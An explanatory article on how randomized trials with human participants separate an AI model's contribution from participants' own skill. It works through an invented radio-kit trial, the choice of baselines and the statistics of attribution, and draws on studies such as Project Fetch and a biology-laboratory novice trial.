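# Separating the model's contribution from human skill when people carry out an AI's instructions

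## How an AI can be tested through a person's hands

Evaluations of AI models usually take place on a computer. The model answers a fixed set of questions, called a benchmark, and a person or a program marks the answers. But a language model can't physically carry out its own instructions for wiring a circuit or stopping a leg from bleeding, so an evaluator who wants to know whether they work needs a person to follow them. This person, called the participant, carries out the task in a laboratory, clinic or workshop while the model gives instructions. Researchers have run such tests with cooking, battlefield first aid, laboratory biology and robot programming.

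Success in this kind of test depends on both the model and the participant, and the finished work does not show how much each contributed. A well-placed tourniquet looks the same whether the participant learned the technique years ago or heard it from the model a minute earlier.

### The loop between model and participant

The participant types or speaks a goal to the model, often with a photograph of what is on the bench. The model replies with a single instruction or a whole procedure, which the participant interprets and acts on. The participant then describes the result to the model or uploads another photograph, or a camera sends video automatically. The model gives the next step or a correction, and the exchange continues until the participant finishes, gives up or runs out of time. An assessor checks the product against a criterion set in advance, preferably without knowing whether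 the participant had access to an AI.

With an ordinary chat window, the participant decides what to ask, when to take a picture and what to leave out. In other designs, software makes some of those decisions. In *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents* (Bellos, Li and colleagues, 2025), participants wore an augmented-reality headset that laid text over their view. Software used the headset's camera to work out which step the wearer had reached, and a language model interpreted the wearer's speech and put the next step into everyday words. If the wearer did something out of order or took too long, the system opened a conversation to find out what was wrong. The steps came from a stored library of tasks, so the study tested a whole system, of which the language model was only one part.

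Twelve students made tea, pinwheel sandwiches and a dessert quesadilla, and applied a tourniquet. Each did every task three times, in varying order, once with only the task's name and goal, once with printed instructions and once with the AI. On first attempts, they succeeded 20% of the time with no instructions, 29% with printed ones and 70% with the AI. These rates are rough, since twelve people and four tasks yield at most 48 first attempts across all three conditions. Success rates with printed instructions and with the AI were far apart even though error rates were similar, at about 18% and 16% of steps. The AI may have caught the mistakes that ruin a task, or the sample may have been too small for the two measures to agree.

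### Why evaluators use people

Using a robot instead of a person would remove human skill from the test, but robots aren't good enough yet. *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark for robot-control programs, includes 18 physical tasks such as capping a pen and plugging in a charger. The best program completed 12.8% of its trials. Human experts with more than 1,500 hours of practice each completed all of theirs by steering the same arms remotely, which shows that the arms were capable of the tasks and the programs' control was inadequate. An ordinary person would presumably do worse than these experts. If an evaluator gave a model's instructions to such a robot, the results would mostly reflect the robot's ability rather than the quality of the instructions.

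Assembly is among the harder tasks for robots. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, reviewed what robots could do on concrete tasks and found none that had attempted to connect the cables inside a PC case. They placed furniture assembly at an early research stage. Robots had managed some precise insertions, such as a key into a lock, but rarely with objects they had not trained on. Long tasks are also difficult. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) notes that even the most impressive demonstrations last only a few minutes. It also describes a robot from Physical Intelligence that succeeded 52% of the time on chores such as peeling an orange, usually at a quarter of human speed or less.

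Evaluators' need for human hands is falling quickly. According to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*, OpenAI's Astra, a language model not designed for physical work, can teach itself to paint a picture with a robotic arm, and the best mechanical hands now rival human ones in dexterity, though not in sensitivity of touch. Tasks that run mainly through software can already require very little from a person. In *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), a model programmed a robot dog while a researcher did little more than plug in a laptop and approve commands. Evaluators still need people for soldering, pipetting or bandaging.

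They would need people for some purposes even if robots were perfect. Governments and AI developers want to know whether a model could enable an untrained person to do dangerous laboratory work, and that is a question about the person as much as the model. The evaluation group METR (2026), in a post on lessons from one such trial, recalls that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. Nobody could tell from that score what a novice would manage at a laboratory bench with the same model to hand. (A novice is a participant with little or no experience of the kind of task tested; each study sets its own limit.)

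### An invented trial with a radio kit

Suppose evaluators give each participant a soldering iron, the parts of a small radio and four hours to build it, but no manual. A participant succeeds if the radio picks up a station within that time. Half the participants are beginners who have never soldered anything. The other half are handy people who have soldered and done small repairs but have never built a radio.

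A computer randomly assigns each person to one of three groups, or arms. The percentages below are the results each arm would have with a very large number of people.

| Arm | What participants may use | Success within four hours |
|---|---|---|
| No help | Kit and tools only | 10% |
| Internet | Kit, tools, search engines, videos and websites | 30% |
| Internet and AI | The same, plus an AI model | 45% |

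A baseline is the condition without the AI that evaluators use for comparison. In this trial, the no-help arm is the unassisted baseline and the internet arm is the internet-only baseline. Uplift is the change in people's performance caused by access to an AI, measured against a stated baseline. The AI's uplift in this trial is 15 percentage points over the internet-only baseline. Uplift can also be zero or negative, although the word suggests improvement.

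### Two questions that one trial may have to answer

Those 15 points measure how much the AI helps a certain group of people, here an even mix of beginners and handy people who already have the internet. People who commission trials often also want to know how good the model's instructions are, and the 15 points can make those instructions look better or worse than they are.

Even if the model's instructions were flawless, the measured uplift could be small, because many beginners would still make bad solder joints and a good free video might already have helped the more capable people in the internet arm build a working radio. If the model instead put one component in the wrong place, a handy participant might notice and move it, and the assessor would record a success that following the instructions exactly would not have produced.

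The field's vocabulary does not help keep the questions apart. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) found leading organisations using "uplift" in conflicting ways. RAND researchers use it for any gain in human performance from access to AI, while OpenAI, when it uses the word at all, has meant the improvement of one model version over another.

METR's post says that a trial with human participants measures a model's capability combined with the participants' ability to use it. If participants are slow to learn to use an AI well, the trial will understate what the model could do for practised users. METR offers this as one hypothesis among several for why people in trials gain less than benchmark scores would suggest. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had run such trials or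 were running one. One interviewee said that studies often conflate how well people perform with AI now with how well they would perform after a few years of getting better at using it. Someone deciding whether to release a model usually cares about the later performance, but the trial measures current performance.

Participants' expectations can also affect the results, because they know whether they have an AI and may become more confident or more careless as a result. This effect confounds a measurement of the instructions' quality, but it arguably belongs in a measurement of how people fare when they have an AI, because people outside the trial will have expectations too.

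Evaluators can assess the model's contribution more directly. Bellos and colleagues defined a measure of how often the system's instruction matched the step the wearer was on, and they tested the camera software separately from the people. Such a measure does not depend on whether the sandwich comes out right, but it also does not show whether anyone could have made it.

### Where a success can come from

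A working radio at the end of four hours may owe something to any of the following, usually to several at once.

- The model's instructions. The model might identify a resistor from a photograph of its coloured bands and tell the participant where it goes.
- Prior knowledge. A handy participant may know that certain components work only one way round, whether or not the model mentions it. In the headset study, participants with no instructions had nothing else to go on, and they still succeeded one time in five.
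- Dexterity. Clean soldering takes a steady hand and some practice. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a pilot study with staff of Los Alamos National Laboratory, holds that in biology skill is often a bigger barrier to an untrained person than knowledge.
- Elicitation skill, meaning the ability to get useful answers out of an AI model. One participant photographs the circuit board and asks which joint looks wrong. Another types that the radio is broken.
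- Other information. Participants with an AI usually have the web as well, and in the trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, people with and without AI models alike named YouTube as their most helpful resource.
- Help from staff. A technician who murmurs "try the other end" has contributed to the result.
- Luck. A doubtful joint may hold just long enough for the assessor to hear the station, and a kit may arrive with a cracked part.

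Random assignment addresses many of these factors at once. Evaluators assign people to arms by lottery, so beginners, skilled people, steady hands and cracked parts are spread across the arms in roughly equal proportions, and the balance improves as the arms get larger. The control arm, which has no AI access, shows what similar people achieve without it, so evaluators can attribute any difference between the arms, beyond what chance contributes, to AI access.

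Random assignment cannot prevent bias that arises afterwards, such as a technician spending more time with one group. It also cannot separate the quality of the AI's instructions from participants' skill at getting useful answers from it, because both affect results only in the group that has the AI. A well-run trial therefore shows much more clearly whether the AI helps people than how good its instructions are.

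### The numbers in a trial report

Chance always plays some part in a trial's results, and trial reports use a few standard figures to describe how much it might matter. For example, a radio trial with 100 people in each arm might happen to match the table exactly, with 30 working radios in the internet arm and 45 in the arm with the AI.

The risk ratio divides one success rate by the other. Here it is 45% divided by 30%, or 1.5, so people with the AI succeeded one and a half times as often as people without it. The odds ratio does the same with odds, which are successes divided by failures. The odds were 45 to 55 with the AI and 30 to 70 without it, so the odds ratio is about 1.9. Both figures are correct, but a reader who mistakes the odds ratio for a ratio of success rates will think that the AI nearly doubled the success rate.

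The odds ratio and the ratio of success rates are close when success is rare and diverge as it becomes more common. Published results can make them easy to confuse. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which used computer-based questions and no laboratory work, describes novices with AI models as 4.16 times more accurate and reports a rise from about 5% to over 17%. Dividing those percentages gives roughly 3.4. The corresponding odds ratio is about 3.9, which is closer to 4.16, and the study labels the interval around 4.16 as an odds-ratio interval.

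A confidence interval gives a range for the true effect. For the radio trial, the 95% confidence interval on the 15-point difference runs from about 2 to about 28 points. If the trial were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true difference. These results are compatible with an AI that barely helps and with one that nearly doubles the success rate. Real intervals can be wider. The main risk ratio that Hong and colleagues report is 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, which is compatible with either considerable harm or considerable help.

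The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed if the AI made no difference. For the radio trial it is 0.03, or about 3 in 100. It is not the probability that the AI has no effect, and a high p-value does not show that the AI has none, since a trial with few participants can easily miss a real effect. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks for a threshold of 0.005 before anyone makes a new causal claim, which the radio trial would not meet.

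## What it means to credit the model

An evaluator who credits a model with a working radio could mean any of three things: that access to the model raised people's chances of building one, that the model's instructions would have been enough for someone who added nothing to them, or that this particular radio would not have worked without the model. Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for another. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues that uplift is hard to measure because it is not well defined. It recommends taking several clearly defined measurements at key points in a task and recording how participants use the AI, rather than relying on a single test of whether uplift occurred.

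### Three claims about a working radio

The claim that access raised the success rate is about a group of people. It compares how often they succeed with the model and how often the same people would have succeeded without it. Nobody can observe the second rate, which is a counterfactual, so the control arm stands in for it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* provides a template for such claims, with slots for the people and the task, the kind of access, the size of the change and its confidence interval, the comparison condition and the period. With 100 people in each arm, the claim from the radio trial would be that among adults, half of whom had soldered before, access to an AI on top of the internet raised the success rate by 15 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 28), compared with the internet alone, in a four-hour session. According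 to the guidelines, if a researcher's claim doesn't fit the template, that is a sign that the researcher is claiming too much.

The model's instructions were complete if a person who followed them exactly, and did nothing else, would have ended up with a working radio.

The model was necessary for a particular success if that participant would have failed without it. Anyone who claims this also has to state what the participant would have had instead, since someone who would have failed with only a soldering iron might have succeeded with an instructional video.

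Each claim can be true while the other two are false. For example, a model that puts one component in the wrong place has not given complete instructions, but access to it may still raise the success rate from 30% to 45% because its other answers help people who notice the mistake. A handy participant who succeeds with the model may be someone who would have found a good video and succeeded without it.

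Now suppose the maker of a different kit has posted a flawless video that everyone finds within minutes, and the model gives the same steps. People succeed equally often with and without the model, and those who succeed with it would have succeeded without it. The model's instructions are complete, but they don't change whether anyone succeeds.

Finally, suppose the model misplaces the component and helps exactly as many people succeed as it causes to fail. One participant can't read the circuit diagram and would have given up, but the model explains the symbols, and she then spots the misplaced component herself and finishes. Another participant abandons a correct video for the model's instructions and fails. The success rate is the same in both arms and the instructions are faulty, but the first participant would not have built her radio without the model.

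People who decide whether to release a model mostly need to know success rates across a population. Completeness matters more to someone who wants to improve the instructions or predict what a machine would do with them. Necessity comes up after the event, for instance when a court has to decide whether a model was responsible for a particular accident.

### What a trial can show about necessity

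Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out how much a trial can reveal about whether a cause was necessary. They define the probability of necessity as the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred. For the radio kit, this is the share of successes with the AI that would have been failures without it.

Each person in a trial builds the radio either with the AI or without it, so the trial can't measure this share exactly and can only set limits on it. If *a* is the success rate with the AI, *b* is the rate without it, and *a* is at least as large as *b*, then the share is at least (*a* − *b*) ÷ *a* and at most the smaller of 1 and (1 − *b*) ÷ *a*.

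For the radio kit, 10% of beginners and 50% of handy people succeed with the internet alone. With the AI added, those rates rise to 20% and 70%.

| | Beginners | Handy people |
|---|---|---|
| Success with the internet only | 10% | 50% |
| Success with the internet and AI | 20% | 70% |
| Share of successes with the AI that needed it | 50–100% | 29–71% |
| Share of failures without the AI that it would have prevented | 11–22% | 40–100% |

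The ranges are wide because the AI could affect individuals in very different ways and still produce the same success rates. Imagine that 100 handy people could each live through the afternoon twice, once with the AI and once without, and that 70 succeed with it and 50 without it, matching the trial's rates. If the AI never causes anyone to fail, all 50 who succeed without it also succeed with it, so only 20 of the 70, or 29%, needed it. At the other extreme, the AI misleads all 30 people who fail with it, and each of them would have succeeded alone. Then only 20 of the 70 would have succeeded anyway, and the other 50, or 71%, needed the AI.

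The 20-point uplift for handy people is the percentage who succeed only with the AI's help minus the percentage who fail only because they used it. It equals the first percentage only if nobody fails because of the AI.

Tian and Pearl use the term "monotonicity" for the assumption that the cause never prevents the outcome. If it holds, the lower limits become exact, at 50% for beginners and 29% for handy people. The assumption is risky for an AI that gives advice. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, models frequently recommended the wrong materials for one of the laboratory tasks. The AI arm was ahead at 21 of the 22 monitored steps, and the exception was the final completion of that task. These results don't prove that the AI caused anyone to fail, but they make that possibility hard to rule out.

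Courts have often required a cause to at least double the risk of a harm before holding someone responsible. Tian and Pearl show that this rule is conservative, because a cause that more than doubles the rate of an outcome was necessary in more than half of the cases. The AI exactly doubles the beginners' success rate, so their range begins at 50%.

Recording people's skill narrows the estimate. From the overall rates of 30% and 45% alone, an evaluator could say only that between 33% and 100% of the successes needed the AI. With skill recorded, the evaluator can also see that 10 of the 50 beginners and 35 of the 50 handy people in the arm succeeded. At most 10 of those beginners and 25 of those handy people can have needed the AI, so the upper limit falls to 35 of 45, or 78%.

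The last row of the table shows the probability of sufficiency, Tian and Pearl's term for the chance that someone who failed without the cause would have succeeded with it. Despite its name, it can't establish that the instructions were complete. Even if the model gave everyone identical answers, at least 40% of the handy people who failed without the AI would have succeeded with it, compared with at most 22% of the beginners who failed without it. Handy people benefit more from access partly because they solder better. To learn whether the instructions were complete, an evaluator would need literal execution, meaning that someone carries them out as given without repairing them.

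### Access and use

A trial assigns access to an AI, but participants decide how much to use it. In Hong and colleagues' trial, participants with AI access averaged 23 prompts a day, but individual use over eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (words and pieces of words). Forty per cent of them never uploaded an image. Four of the 76 people in the internet arm admitted to occasional AI use, although excluding them did not change any conclusion.

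Participants could also switch freely among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and two new models became available during the trial. The results therefore show the effect of access to a changing set of models, and can't be used to isolate the contribution of any one model.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends intention-to-treat as the main analysis, which compares participants by the arm they were assigned to, whether or not they used the AI. This preserves the benefit of random assignment and measures the effect of access to the AI. As a secondary check, it recommends estimating the effect among compliers, the people who use the AI if given access and don't otherwise.

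Suppose a quarter of the people in the radio trial's AI arm never open the chat window, and nobody in the internet arm uses an AI. If access makes no difference to people who don't use it, the whole 15-point difference comes from the other three quarters, and the effect among them is 15 ÷ 0.75, or 20 points. The calculation fails if access does affect people who don't use it. For example, a participant might take more risks with the soldering iron because help is available, even if they never ask for it.

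Simply comparing heavy users of the AI with light users could mislead, because people choose how much to use it. A participant whose radio is silent may send 50 questions, while one whose radio works sends two. The heavy users could then do worse even if every answer helped them. In Hong and colleagues' trial, participants who used the models more were not clearly more successful at the cell culture task (odds ratio 1.39, confidence interval 0.71 to 2.73). The researchers take this as evidence against a simple relationship between more use and more success, and they suggest that effective use may take more prompting skill than participants had. The result could also arise if the AI was useful but struggling participants turned to it most often.

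Another analysis in the same trial selected participants by attendance, which doesn't measure how much they used the AI. Among all participants, 68.8% of those with AI access and 55.3% of those without it succeeded at the cell culture task (p = 0.059). Among the 128 who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). These 128 people did not necessarily use the AI much, since a single recorded interaction with the study's tools was enough to count as engagement. Each arm had 64 of them, but the two groups may have been different sorts of people. For instance, if the AI kept some discouraged participants coming, the groups would no longer be similar.

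A developer controls access to a model but has little control over its use, so the effect of access is usually the right one for release decisions. But that effect will change as people's habits change. If the quarter of radio builders who ignored the AI started to use it and benefited as much as the others, the effect of access would rise from 15 points to 20 without any improvement in the model.

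### Why there is no single way to divide the credit

People often ask how much of a success was due to the AI and how much to the person. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a genetics article first published in 1974, Lewontin (2006) argued that such a question has no answer when causes interact. If two men lay bricks, we can count how many each laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks doesn't tell us how much of the wall each built.

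Skill and AI interact in the radio trial, because the AI's effect depends on the skill of the person using it.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Difference the AI makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| Handy people | 50% | 70% | 20 points |
| Difference between the groups | 40 points | 50 points | |

A handy person with the AI is 60 percentage points more likely to succeed than a beginner without it. If we start with the beginner and add the AI first, the AI contributes 10 points and skill contributes the remaining 50. If we add skill first, it contributes 40 points and the AI contributes 20. The AI's share therefore depends on the order, and nothing in the trial makes either order the correct one.

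The 10 points in dispute are the interaction between skill and AI, which appears only when both are present.

Lewontin argued that how much of the variation among people each cause explains depends on who is in the population, so calculating it, as researchers often do, doesn't avoid the problem. The uplift in the radio trial also depends on who takes part. It is 15 points with equal numbers of beginners and handy people, but it would be 11 with nine beginners for every handy person and 19 with the proportions reversed, even though the model and its effect on each kind of person would be unchanged. Lewontin wanted researchers to study what he called the norm of reaction, a table of the outcome for every combination of causes, which for the radio kit means the four success rates.

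### The Shapley average

If someone insists on a single division of credit, the best-known method is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. It averages what each contributor adds over every possible order of adding them. The AI adds 10 points in one order and 20 in the other, so it gets 15. Skill adds 50 or 40, so it gets 45. This splits the interaction equally between them. The AI's 15 points match the trial's overall uplift only because the trial had equal numbers of beginners and handy people. A different mix would change the uplift but not the Shapley value.

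One argument for the average is that the credit it assigns never adds up to more than the total benefit. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, describes two donors whose gifts produce 15 units of benefit together and none alone. If each donor claims whatever would have been lost without them, each claims 15, and the claims add up to twice the benefit. The Shapley value gives them 7.5 each. Double counting can also lead to bad decisions. In Sempere's example, the donors could instead have funded separate projects that produced 10 units each, for a total of 20. Donors maximising their own counterfactual impact would choose the joint project, because 15 is more than 10, and the total benefit would be 5 units lower.

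The same double counting occurs with the radio. A handy person who has the AI would lose 20 points without it and 50 points without the skill. Those losses add up to 70 points, although there are only 60 to divide.

The other main argument for the Shapley value is a mathematical proof that it is the only rule that satisfies four conditions. The shares must add up to the total. Contributors who always make the same difference must get the same share, and a contributor who never makes any difference must get nothing. When there are two tasks, each contributor's share for both together must equal the sum of their shares for each. Most people would accept these conditions if they were dividing a bonus among colleagues.

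Critics can reply that the average is still a convention, and the radio example supports them. Another common rule for sharing joint gains divides the interaction in proportion to what each contributor achieves alone. The AI alone adds 10 points and skill alone adds 40, so the AI would get a fifth of the interaction, for a total of 12 points. The average gives it 15, and no experiment with radio kits could show that 15 is the right figure rather than 12.

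The average also depends on how the contributors are listed. Suppose an evaluator splits skill into knowledge and dexterity, and a person with only one of them does no better than a beginner. The three contributors can then be added in six orders. The AI adds 20 points in the two orders where it comes last and 10 in the other four. Its average falls from 15 points to about 13, although no success rate has changed.

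Whether skill and AI interact at all depends on how their effects are measured. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a set of guidelines for medical researchers, points out that an interaction can differ depending on whether effects are measured as differences or as ratios. In percentage points, the AI helps handy people twice as much as beginners. As a ratio of success rates, it helps beginners more, since it doubles their success rate and multiplies that of handy people by only 1.4. In odds, it helps both groups almost equally, with odds ratios of 2.25 for beginners and 2.33 for handy people. So skill and AI reinforce each other when the effect is measured in percentage points, barely do so in odds, and don't in ratios of success rates.

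There is often a good reason to prefer one order anyway. People already have their skills when a developer releases a model, so the natural question is what the AI adds. It adds 10 points for a beginner and 20 for a handy person, and no averaging is needed. Someone who runs a soldering course for people who already have the AI would instead ask what skill adds, which is 50 points.

Reporting the interaction separately avoids having to divide it. *Effects of intravenous human albumin, enteral cilostazol, and combination therapy* does this for two treatments given to patients after a brain haemorrhage. It calculates the effect of each treatment alone, the effect of each when added to the other, and the interaction. In the same format, the radio trial would report 10 points for the AI alone, 40 for skill alone, 60 for both and 10 for the interaction. Reporting these figures seems better than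 reporting a Shapley value for almost any purpose, because readers can calculate the Shapley value from them but can't do the reverse.

Unlike doctors in the medical case, who can assign both treatments at random, evaluators can't assign people a history of soldering. The 40-point gap between beginners and handy people may therefore partly reflect patience, eyesight or any other difference between the groups. The trial supports a causal claim about the AI's effect within each group, but a much weaker one about the effect of skill.

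### Adding a condition in which the model works alone

When a model can do a task without a person, evaluators can measure its performance directly. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) explains that researchers who study human–AI teams call it complementarity when a team does better than either the people or the AI alone. A trial that compares people who have an AI with people who don't can't detect complementarity, because the AI might have done better still on its own.

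*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) compared all three conditions (people alone, a language model alone, and the two together) in a study of decisions about how much stock to order. People working with the model scored 0.534 on average, about 10% higher than the 0.484 scored by the better of the two working separately. All three conditions used the same sequences of customer demand and deliveries and included advice from a conventional ordering algorithm. The work was done on a computer, so manual skill did not matter.

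Project Fetch, an experiment by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, comes closer to physical work. In August 2025, Anthropic gave eight of its researchers and engineers, none with extensive robotics experience, a day to make robot dogs fetch beach balls. It randomly assigned four to a team with Claude and four to a team with only the internet. The teams first steered their robots with the manufacturer's controller, then had to connect their own computers and write a steering program, and finally had to program the robot to find and fetch the ball by itself.

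Ilie and colleagues report that the team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team six. On four programming tasks that both teams finished, the team with Claude took 181 minutes and the other took 361. These tasks were connecting to the robot's camera, connecting to its lidar (a sensor that measures the surroundings with laser light), writing the steering program and tracking the robot's position. The team without Claude was faster at the last two, so it was slower only at making the connections. Incorrect claims online had led that team to discard the easiest method.

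Before the event, Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.1, the model the team would use, could do the tasks alone. It could not, and got stuck connecting to the robot. In June 2026, Anthropic tried again with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7. Ilie and colleagues report that it finished the four tasks in 9 minutes 35 seconds.

| Who did the four tasks | August 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People without Claude | 361 minutes, with a hint | Not repeated |
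| People with Claude | 181 minutes, with Opus 4.1 | Not tested |
| Claude alone | Opus 4.1 failed | Opus 4.7 took 9 minutes 35 seconds |

The model-alone attempts are most useful for judging whether the model's work was complete. Opus 4.1 could not connect to the robot on its own, so the people on the team with Claude must have contributed something essential, even though Claude wrote much of the code. Without that attempt, a reader might have taken the 180-minute difference between the teams as a measure of what the model could do by itself. Opus 4.7 needed almost no human help with the four tasks. It also wrote a program to detect the ball, and with that task included it averaged about 12 minutes over three runs, compared with 264 minutes for the earlier team with Claude. It still could not program the robot to fetch the ball, because it got the robot behind the ball but could not control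 the push well enough. A researcher with more robotics experience later succeeded.

People completed six of the eight tasks without Claude, so those tasks did not require it. Only the team with Claude completed a seventh task, detecting the ball. The other team ran out of time, and nobody knows whether it would have succeeded with another day.

The evidence that access improved performance is weaker than the halved time suggests. There was only one team in each condition, so a single person who was good at networking could have accounted for the difference. The organisers also felt sorry for the team without Claude and gave it a hint about connecting to the robot. Most of the later tasks depended on that connection, so the team might have finished far fewer of them without the hint, which probably made Claude's effect look smaller. The participants' familiarity with Claude probably made the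 effect look larger. They all used it every day at work, and those who had to do without it said how strange this felt. Ilie and colleagues expect a smaller difference among people less familiar with AI, who would take longer to benefit from Claude and would miss it less. The experiment can't show which of these distortions was greater.

The table doesn't show whether people slow the model down. Opus 4.7 alone was almost 19 times as fast as the team with Claude, but that comparison both removes the people and changes the model. Opus 4.1 failed without people. Nobody tested a team with Opus 4.7, so such a team might have been slower than the model alone, or it might have used the time saved to solve the fetching problem.

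Missing combinations like this are common because people are expensive to test. One interviewee in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the interview study, said that researchers can't simply rerun a human trial on another model as they would a benchmark, because they would need to recruit new participants. Another said that even the same people would perform differently six months later because they would be more familiar with AI. A new team with Opus 4.7 would therefore differ from the old team in more than the model it used.

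Unlike the people in the radio trial, those in Project Fetch mostly wrote code with Claude and did not follow its directions step by step. They chose which approaches to pursue, and some of their choices went badly. When Claude's team had almost solved the tracking problem but had the coordinates flipped, it switched to a completely different approach before returning to fix the error. It also trained its program to look for a green ball, and the robot had trouble when the ball was on green artificial grass. These decisions affected the team's results, but they are little evidence of whether an untrained person could follow a model's instructions with a soldering iron. Anthropic could remove the people from most of the work because it was programming, but the radio trial can't have a model-alone condition because someone has to solder the joints.

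## Baselines without the AI: no help and internet only

In the radio trial, 10% of participants build a working radio with no help, 30% with the internet only, and 45% with both the internet and the AI. The success rate with the AI is therefore 35 percentage points above the unassisted baseline and 15 above the internet-only baseline. A reader who learns only that the AI "raised success by 35 points" can't judge whether it did much that a search engine would not have done.

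### What each baseline subtracts

The unassisted baseline measures what people can do with the kit alone. In the no-help arm, 10% get a radio working through prior knowledge, the markings on the circuit board, trial and error, and luck. Subtracting this from the AI arm's success rate leaves 35 percentage points, which are the combined effect of every source of information in the AI arm.

The internet-only baseline also subtracts what people can find online themselves and use within four hours. Internet access raises scores by 20 points for participants without AI, and the AI adds 15 more.

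The 35 points are the combined effect of the AI and the internet, because participants in the AI arm had both. Measuring the effect of the AI by itself would take a fourth arm with the model and no browser. If 40% succeeded in that arm, the AI would add 30 points for people who had no other help, but still only 15 for people with the internet. The gain is smaller for the second group because an explanation of the circuit diagram is less useful to someone who has already found one.

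The argument for the internet-only baseline is that almost everyone who can use an AI model can also use a search engine. A developer deciding whether to release a model wants to know what the release would change, and people will have the internet either way. A model could easily improve on the unassisted baseline even if it gave people only information they could have found online in ten minutes.

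Evaluators still have reasons to want an unassisted arm. Some people work without a connection, such as a ship's engineer with a model stored on a laptop, and a comparison with the internet is irrelevant to them. An unassisted arm also helps to show whether people lack information. If the no-help and internet arms had done equally well in the radio trial, the likely explanation would be that people fail at soldering, and evaluators could expect little from any source of advice. An unassisted arm will also change less over five years than an internet arm, because tools like soldering irons change more slowly than the internet.

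The practical objection to adding a no-help arm is that it costs money and may reveal very little. Hardly anyone would succeed at a difficult laboratory task with no source of information, which is probably why biology trials have mostly used the internet-only baseline.

People who run trials have not settled on a standard comparison. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 practitioners in July and August 2025, which covered 16 studies. Some studies limited the comparison group to basic web searches or other tools without AI, while others gave it human experts or alternative software. One interviewee observed that the comparison is always with some existing technology, and that people stop calling a technology AI once they are used to it. Programmers, for example, had code completion long before they had AI assistants, so a trial of an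 assistant has to specify whether the comparison group keeps code completion.

The interviewees wanted researchers to name the tool or way of working that the AI would replace, and to agree on standard comparison conditions for common settings. They came mostly from universities and research institutes, and only one worked for an AI company, so companies' internal trials may follow conventions that the interviews did not cover.

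### A printed protocol or an older model

A control arm can also work from a fixed written protocol, a sheet of instructions that participants can read but can't ask questions of. If evaluators print the AI's own instructions, both arms start with the same material. Any difference in results then comes from being able to talk to the model, for instance to ask what a symbol means or to send a photograph of a bad joint. If an expert writes the sheet instead, the trial compares the AI with a good manual. A model could do worse than that manual and still be the best guide available to most people.

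The headset study of cooking and first aid compared the AI with printed instructions and with no instructions. Participants' first attempts succeeded 70% of the time with the AI, 29% with printed instructions and 20% with none. If the sheet and the headset gave the same steps, then having the steps added only 9 points, and the other 41 came from how the system delivered them. But the study was so small that 9 points is only one or two attempts.

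Giving the control arm a printed protocol also removes part of the task. Much of the difficulty of the radio kit is working out what goes where and in what order, and participants with a protocol can skip that. The comparison is therefore poor evidence about whether people given only a goal could make a finished product.

Evaluators can also give the control arm an older AI model, which measures what a new release adds for people who could keep using its predecessor. Unlike the other baselines, this one lets evaluators hide from participants which arm they are in. Everyone has an AI, so any effect of expecting help from one should be about the same in both arms.

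The drawback is that a series of small improvements can go undetected. Suppose four successive models each raise the success rate for the radio kit by 5 percentage points. Together they add 20 points, as much as the internet does, but a trial with 100 people in each arm would fail to detect any one of these gains about nine times in ten. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called this a "boiling frog" problem, in which gradual changes in the baseline hide a large change in what people can do.

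METR reports that most of the costs of a laboratory trial are fixed and that another model is easy to add once participants are in place. Each new arm still needs enough people for a useful comparison.

### The Active Site trial

The largest public trial of AI assistance for novices in a biology laboratory used an internet-only baseline. Hong and colleagues ran it for Active Site, a research nonprofit, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. The 153 novices had at most two weeks' hands-on experience with the main techniques. They worked alone in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over 39 four-hour sessions. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 novices to the AI arm and 76 to the internet-only arm.

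| Resource | Internet arm | AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| Search engines, videos, databases and online textbooks | Yes | Yes |
| Forums and social media | Reading only | Reading only |
| Email, messaging and chat rooms | No | No |
| AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI | No | Yes |
| Other AI models | No | No |

The ban on posting and messaging kept human experts out of both arms. Otherwise a participant could have asked a biologist on a forum, and the baseline would have been the internet plus expert advice. Everyone took a four-hour course in using AI before the random assignment, so the course can't explain a difference between the arms. The models ran without the safety classifiers that developers use to block dangerous requests, so participants met fewer refusals than members of the public might have.

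To keep AI out of the internet arm, the researchers supplied the laptops and phones and blocked all known AI tools, including search engines' AI summaries, on both the devices and the network. The two arms worked in separate spaces, and participants were not allowed to study the tasks outside the sessions.

Participants knew which arm they were in, but the people who assessed their work did not. Each participant labelled samples with a secret code, and the assessors received samples from both arms mixed together. The two couriers who collected the samples knew the assignments but took no part in the assessment or data analysis.

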